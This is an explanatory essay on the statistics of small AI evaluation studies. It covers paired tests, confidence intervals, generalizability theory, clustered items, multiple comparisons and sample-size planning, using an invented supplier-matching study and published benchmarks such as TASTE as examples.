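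A *p*-value of 0.21 also does not mean that there is a 21% chance that the model and the analyst are equally good. To calculate that chance, the researcher has to assume how likely various differences were before the test. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, then after 11 against 5 there is a 93% probability that the model would win most of its disagreements with this analyst. That sounds much more impressive than a *p*-value of 0.21, although it comes from the same 16 pairs. But under that assumption, a model that wins every disagreement is as plausible beforehand as one that wins half. Someone who had expected a close contest should end up well below 93%.

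A paired comparison usually measures the gap more precisely than two separate tests, because a difficult pair tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. Pairing hardly helps in the invented study, because the model and the analyst are both right on 21 pairs, close to the average of 20.8 (0.8 × 0.65 × 40) expected if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes would probably overlap more on real records, since pairs like Tarn Valves and Orrin Flow Systems are hard for nearly everyone.

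### From five analysts to people like them

The comparison so far has used only one analyst. All five together gave 200 judgements, of which 130 were right. These are not 200 separate cases, because the analysts all answered the same 40 pairs. If those pairs happen to be unusually hard, all five scores will be low together. Wilson's formula gives a range of 58% to 71% for 130 out of 200, but it doesn't account for this.

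A better way to estimate how such analysts do on average is to treat the five scores as the sample. Their mean is 26 pairs and their standard deviation is 3.2, so the standard error is 3.2/√5, or 1.4 pairs. Because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval is 26 ± 3.9 pairs, or about 55% to 75%.

The model's 80% is above that range of 55% to 75%, which is fairly good evidence that it beats the average analyst of this kind on these 40 pairs. This is compatible with the lack of good evidence that it beats the analyst who scored 26, because the range allows for different analysts on the same pairs, whereas McNemar's test compares the model with that one analyst and allows for different pairs.

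To account for the choice of pairs when comparing the model with all five analysts, the researcher can take the model's mark on each pair (1 or 0) and subtract the share of analysts who got it right. The average of these 40 differences is 0.15. If their standard deviation is 0.45, the gap is 15 ± 14 points. This range is narrower than the one for a single analyst because averaging five people's marks reduces the chance variation in them.

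| Claim about the gap | What could have been different | Range |
|---|---|---|
| These five analysts on these 40 pairs | Nothing | 15 points exactly |
| Analysts like them on these 40 pairs | The analysts | 5 to 25 points |
| These five analysts on pairs like these | The pairs | 1 to 29 points |
| Analysts like them on pairs like these | Both | Wider than 1 to 29 points |

All four rows treat the model's score of 32 as fixed, although another run could score 30 or 34. They also assume the answer key has no errors.

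Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to distinguish such claims. It applies generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to work out how much of the variation in scores comes from the raters, the tasks and the occasion. Kishore calls each of these conditions a facet. The rater facet, for example, is "random" if the raters stand for a larger group, and "fixed" if the claim is only about those particular raters.

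In Kishore's simulated example, three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English, each using four wordings of the same instructions. The main measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the learners' answers. Reliability is 0.93 if the three models stand for capable models in general, but 0.98 if the claim is only about those three, because their individual rating tendencies no longer count as error. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

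Analysts can also be treated as fixed or random. They are fixed in the claim "The model outscored these five accounts assistants" and random in the claim "The model outscores accounts assistants", which a formula alone cannot justify. The calculation assumes that the five are a random draw from some larger group, but those in the supplier study came from one agency in Leeds, had passed a screening test and were the first available. The only group they might plausibly represent is the agency's assistants who could pass that test.

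Five people are also too few to show how much such analysts vary. In Kishore's example, the estimate of how much the three models differ in severity is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, roughly a 200-fold range. For the five analysts, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 9.1 pairs. When a facet has few members, Kishore advises reporting such intervals, using Bayesian estimates, or treating the facet as fixed and limiting the claim to those members. With five analysts, limiting the claim is usually the sensible choice.

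Kishore also shows why running a model repeatedly isn't enough to measure its reliability. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once prompts and models could vary. Running the supplier test five times with one prompt therefore doesn't measure how much the wording of that prompt matters.

### Cases that share a table

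Wilson's formula and McNemar's test both assume that cases are independent, but cases about the same table often aren't. If a test has five questions on each of eight tables, a model that misreads one table's heading may get all five questions about that table wrong.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent questions would give the same precision. With *m* questions per table and a correlation of *r* between results on the same table, *n* questions are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, the 40 questions are equivalent to 40 / 2.2, or about 18. The Wilson interval for a score of 80% then widens from 65%–90% to 57%–92%.

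A researcher has to estimate *r* from the same few tables. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions and found that a standard correction for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width at every size. A small study can more easily avoid the problem by using one question per table, which in the supplier ledger means using each record in at most one pair.

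The table-combining study has this problem too. Its best program beat the students' majority vote by three questions, a lead that might come from a single pair of tables.

### Trying many models or many subsets

A researcher who finds a *p*-value of 0.21 may look for a lower one by testing only foreign suppliers, only pairs with a missing number, or another prompt. If there is no real difference in any of 20 independent tests, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05.

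A simple remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the model would have to win 15 of 16 disputed pairs. Because this is so demanding, a small study is better off with one main comparison, which the researcher chooses before seeing any results. The researcher can still report how many other comparisons there were and present them as ideas to check on new cases.

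### TASTE: 92 pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) raises nearly all of these problems. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. (It is unrelated to *TasteVal* and *TasteBench*.) The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%.

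No researcher took the test to produce that 77%. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then talked with a partner and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the test only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer for the pair.

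For the human figure, Baig and colleagues used the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the key. When both proposals answered the same question, they counted how often these two researchers agreed with the key. When the proposals answered different questions, often nobody else had scored both, so they picked one of the available scores at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. They say this approximates assigning a different person to score each proposal.

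This is a sensible way to get a human baseline from existing scores, and it avoids scoring people against their own votes. But it measures how often researchers agree, and the 77% could easily have been a different number:

| How the human figure is calculated | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, on the 85 pairs without a tie | 77% |
| Same estimate, counting the 7 ties as half right | 75% |
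| Only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |
| Different random choices of which pairs to leave out | 70% to 82% |
| The 52 pairs without the four commonest proposals | About 70% |

The choice of pairs mattered because a few proposals appeared in many of them. One was in 40 of the 166 pairs that met the other conditions. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92, but they could have met that limit by removing different pairs.

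The selection may also have made people look better than they are on ordinary proposals. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was higher when they were strongly confident after a discussion, and higher still when the scores were further apart. Baig and colleagues checked these conditions on the same judgements that gave the 77%, so some of the improvement may be luck. I don't expect all of it to be, since people naturally agree more about proposals that seem clearly different.

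Fable 5 got 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%), with a Wilson interval of 50% to 69%. Baig and colleagues describe this result as narrowly above chance, but random guessing would give a score at least that far from 50% about 8% of the time. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed randomly and independently, the best score would have been about 60% on average.

There is better evidence that Fable 5 agreed with the key less often than the other researchers did. Baig and colleagues report its accuracy separately for pairs on which most of the other researchers' comparisons matched the key and pairs on which most didn't. The percentages correspond to these counts, which leave out 13 pairs with no majority:

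| | Fable 5 right | Fable 5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers right | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Other researchers wrong | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 49 | 30 | 79 |

The 32 disputed pairs split 23 to 9 in favour of the researchers, which gives a *p*-value of 0.02. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of those account for 40 pairs, so this result is less convincing than it would be if the pairs were separate cases. A model that misjudges one frequently used proposal can get as many as ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, with an interval of 48% to 74%. The human estimate was about 70%, so the gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

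The ten researchers are also a small sample. One of them set the answer key for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test depends heavily on that person's taste. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their researchers may not represent the field.

Some of the subsets look more favourable to Fable 5. When the proposals answered different questions and the model could see those questions, it scored 69% on 74 pairs. Random guessing would score that high only about one time in 1,000. But the same table has 76 such figures (19 models, two kinds of pair, and questions shown or hidden), so one high score is less surprising than that probability suggests.

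On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Baig and colleagues suggest that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, which the instructions told them not to do. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points, which supports this explanation. The agreement among models is weaker evidence because they all judged the same 18 pairs.

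People and models also had different tasks. The researchers scored three proposals at a time and discussed them with a colleague, while the models compared two without discussion. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither side had enough time or resources, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time and better tools, both scores might rise, and the gap could widen or narrow.

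The lowest of the 19 scores was 41%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the 92 pairs were independent, a score would have to be 39% or lower to make guessing an unlikely explanation. Because some proposals are repeated, it would have to be lower still. A score reliably below chance would mean that the model consistently preferred proposals that the researchers liked less. Testing newer models could show whether they agree with the key more often, but the human figure would remain just as uncertain without new proposals or researchers.

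## How many cases and analysts a firmer answer needs

The model beat one analyst by 15 points on 40 pairs of supplier records, but the paired test couldn't rule out luck. Before running a second study, the researcher should work out how many pairs would be enough. The number depends on statistical power, the chance that a study will produce a significant result if a real difference exists. By convention, researchers aim for at least 80%.

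Suppose the true gap is 15 points, and exactly one of the two parties is right on 40% of pairs, as in the invented study. The online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.842√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *d* is the share on which exactly one party is right, and *g* is the true gap. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With *d* at 0.4 and *g* at 0.15, the top of the fraction is (1.240 + 0.517)², or 3.087. Dividing by 0.0225 gives 137.2, so the study needs 138 pairs.

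| True gap | Pairs needed for 80% power | Power with 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,254 | 8% |
| 15 points | 138 | 32% |
| 25 points | 48 | 72% |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap a third as large takes about nine times as many pairs. The firm has only 1,000 flagged pairs, and by this formula even all of them would be too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably. The number of pairs needed also depends on how often exactly one of the two parties is right. If that happened on 20% of pairs instead of 40%, 68 pairs would be enough to detect a 15-point gap.

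These figures are slightly optimistic for the exact version of the paired test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact test has considerably less power than the large-sample version. In the supplier study, the exact test has about 25% power with 40 pairs and would need about 150 pairs to reach 80%.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real difference, and when it does find one, it tends to overstate its size. With 40 pairs, the exact test reaches significance only with a lopsided result such as 13 against 3, a gap of 25 points. If the true gap is 15 points, the studies that reach significance show an average gap of about 27 points.

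Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) showed how common this problem was in language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference in the field, in which people rated the output of computer systems. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. About a third of the experiments didn't report the number of ratings per item.

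Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments, using large existing datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large difference, almost a whole point on a five-point scale.

They also released tools for calculating power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether legal sentences keep their meaning, used one of these tools and reported a power of 0.33 for the comparison between its two best automatic measures. The study had five human evaluators. Reporting the power is good practice because it lets readers see that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

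Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the gap that the same study observed, because the result only restates the *p*-value. The observed gap may also be exaggerated, so it is risky to use when planning the next study. The researcher should instead ask the firm for the smallest gap that would change its decision. If the firm would switch to the model for a 10-point improvement, a study designed to detect a 15-point improvement is too small.

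### Analysts, cases and their interaction

The 138 pairs would settle whether the model is better than one particular analyst. To compare the model with accounts assistants in general, the researcher has to allow for three sources of chance variation in the gap:

variance of the gap = *A*²/*a* + *C*²/*c* + *I*²/(*a* × *c*)

The study has *a* analysts and *c* cases, and every analyst answers every case. *A*, *C* and *I* are standard deviations:

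- *A* measures how much analysts differ in overall ability.
- *C* measures how much the gap varies from case to case. The model may beat nearly every analyst on Tarn Valves and Orrin Flow Systems, and lose to most of them on another pair.
- *I* measures the interaction, meaning that different analysts find different cases difficult. It also includes random slips, because a study in which each analyst answers each case once can't separate the two.

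Each variance term shrinks only when the study includes more of its source, such as cases or analysts. The square root of the terms' sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one.

Suppose *A* is 0.05, *C* is 0.45 and *I* is 0.40. With five analysts and 40 cases, the variance is 0.0005 + 0.0051 + 0.0008 = 0.0064, and the standard error is 8.0 points. The 95% range for the 15-point gap is therefore about −1 to 31 points, or a little wider with so few analysts.

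| Analysts | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 80 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 80 | 5.5 points |

Doubling the number of analysts hardly helps because most of the variance comes from the cases. The standard error would stay above 7 points with 40 cases and a thousand analysts, but would fall to 2.7 points with a thousand cases and five analysts.

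These standard deviations are invented, and the answer depends on them. If *A* were 0.15, so that the analysts' true abilities typically differed by 15 points instead of 5, doubling the analysts would help almost as much as doubling the cases (8.8 points against 8.6). The five scores in the supplier study fit either value.

Researchers can add other sources of variation in the same way. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) allows for different models, prompt templates and answer formats, and divides each interaction by the number of conditions the study averages over. A supplier study that used several prompts could add a term for prompts.

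### When the raters matter most

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Two Emojis of Difference*. They asked eight language models to summarise a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then each rated every model's emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 judgements.

This looks like plenty of data, and the usual test, which compares the models' average ratings across sentences, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as a sample of possible annotators, none of the 28 differences was significant. A test based on three annotators has little power, so this isn't evidence that the models are equally good. But it does mean that the ranking could easily change with other annotators, and the study's own results show such changes:

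| Whose ratings count | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators | Gemma 3 27B | 3rd |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1st |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4th |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8th (last) |

Dropping one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases, although the paper's abstract claims that it always did.

Sadab and Sakhawat used generalizability theory to calculate how reliable the models' average ratings were and how many annotators would be enough. The reliability was 0.34, and researchers often want at least 0.8. With the same 290 sentences, the study would need 27 annotators to reach 0.8 and 70 to reach 0.9. With three annotators, even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. The figure of 27 is rough because it depends on how much three people happened to differ.

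The annotators' average ratings were 2.9, 4.4 and 3.3. This difference in generosity doesn't affect the ranking by itself, since a generous annotator raises every model's score. As Kishore explains, the order changes only when raters favour different things. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji. Gemma used 5.0 emojis on average and Grok 4 Fast used 2.6, so this annotator would have given Gemma an advantage of about 0.8 points over Grok 4 Fast, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart overall. Rating more sentences can't correct for this, because the annotator's taste affects every rating.

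In the supplier study, the answer key determines the model's score, so an analyst who dislikes the model's answers can't lower it. The analysts affect only the human score, where a good analyst and a bad one partly cancel out. In the emoji study, the annotators' opinions were the only measure of the models' quality.

The judges who make the key are more like the emoji annotators, at least on ambiguous pairs. If two of the three take "company" to mean the legal entity, every pair like Calloway Freight and its subsidiary will get the answer "no". Adding 100 such pairs would only repeat that interpretation. The researcher would need more judges to find out how people in general read the question, or a definition from the firm to make it unambiguous.

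### Readers of medical scans

Even with an answer key, a handful of people may not be enough. Radiology researchers often compare two kinds of scan by having several doctors read both, then checking the readings against other evidence of which patients have the disease. In one such study, five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta in two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from that study to calculate how many patients a new study would need for 80% power to detect a given difference between the scans.

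| Readers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

The difference was 0.05 in the chance that a reader finds a random diseased patient's scan more suspicious than a random healthy patient's, a common measure of accuracy. To draw conclusions about only the five readers in the study, the researchers would need 126 patients instead of 213.

Readers matter so much here because some benefit more than others from one kind of scan. The supplier study would have the same problem if it compared the same assistants with and without the model's suggestions, since some would use the suggestions much better than others. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the claim to the people who took part. Five analysts therefore just meet a reasonable minimum.

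### More items or more raters

On a fixed budget, every extra rater per item means fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google's research on how to divide the budget between the two. The full study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used a simulator based on real human ratings, mostly on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

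The simulator produced simulated answers from humans and two models, one of which was worse by a known amount. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 human answers, with between 1 and 500 answers per item, and checked which combinations were enough to detect the difference between the models. They scored the models in several ways, including accuracy against the most common human answer and total variation, which measures how far a model's spread of answers is from the human spread. If people split 80 to 20 and the model's answers split 50 to 50, the total variation is 0.3.

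The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result for three of the collections.

| Collection | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Social media comments, rated for toxicity | 2,500 answers, 1 per item | 1,000 answers, 120 per item |
| Chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 1,000 answers, 1 per item | 500 answers, 80 per item |
| Comments rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 answers, 2 per item | 1,000 answers, 140 per item |

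Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. The table shows that this applies mainly to studies of how opinions are distributed. For measuring accuracy, one or two raters per item were usually best. In one simulation with a total of 2,500 answers, the better model had higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater for each of 2,500 items, but only 70% with five raters for each of 500.

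One exception was a collection of tweets with 12 possible labels, where the smallest successful budget had 100 raters per item even for accuracy, probably because one person's answer is a poor guide to the most common answer with so many options.

An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also looked for the smallest successful budgets. When it scored models by average error, the best design had 50 or 100 ratings per item in six of seven collections.

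Some of these designs would be unwise in practice. At 120 answers per comment, a thousand answers cover only about eight comments, and a researcher who happened to pick eight unusual ones would learn little about the rest. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data, because collecting it would cost too much.

The raters in these simulations set the standard for scoring the models, so they correspond to the three judges in the supplier study, not the five analysts. A researcher who wants to know how often the model is right should spend the money on more pairs, as long as the answer key is good. More pairs also give a better estimate of how often the model makes rare but serious mistakes, such as merging two separate companies. More judges per pair are worth paying for if the aim is to learn how people divide on ambiguous cases,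 or whether a model's uncertainty matches theirs.

### Spending 400 judgements

Suppose the researcher can collect 400 judgements from accounts assistants, twice as many as before. Ten analysts could each answer 40 pairs, or five could each answer 80. The table uses the same invented standard deviations as before (0.05, 0.45 and 0.40).

| | 10 analysts, 40 pairs | 5 analysts, 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|
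| Standard error of the gap | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Power to detect a true gap of 15 points | 51% | 73% |
| True gap needed for 80% power | 21 points | 16 points |
| Ambiguous pairs, if they are a fifth of the total | 8 | 16 |
| Judgements needed for the key, with three judges per pair | 120 | 240 |

The second design is better for measuring the accuracy gap, though it still has less than 80% power to detect a 15-point gap. It also covers twice as many pairs, so it gives the firm a better idea of the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

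The first design gives more information about people. With five analysts, the true standard deviation of their scores could be nearly three times the observed one, but with ten it is unlikely to be even twice as large. Ten answers per pair also make it easier to notice a pair that divides people, but they are too few to measure the division accurately. If accounts assistants in general were evenly split on Calloway, the share of "yes" answers among ten of them could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

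The comparison is slightly unfair to the first design because each new pair also needs an answer in the key. Including the judges' work, the first design takes 520 judgements and the second takes 640. With only 520 judgements in total, five analysts could answer 65 pairs, with a standard error of 6.4 points. That is still lower than the first design's 7.6, so adding pairs remains the better way to measure the gap unless the judges cost much more than the analysts.

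Hillis and Schartz also describe a design in which each reader gets different cases. Five analysts could each answer 80 pairs that no other analyst sees, 400 in total. The standard error would fall to 3.8 points, enough for 80% power to detect a gap of about 11 points. But the researcher couldn't calculate a majority vote or, as with the StatQA students, tell a weak analyst from a difficult set of pairs. The three judges would also have to make 1,200 judgements in total for the key.
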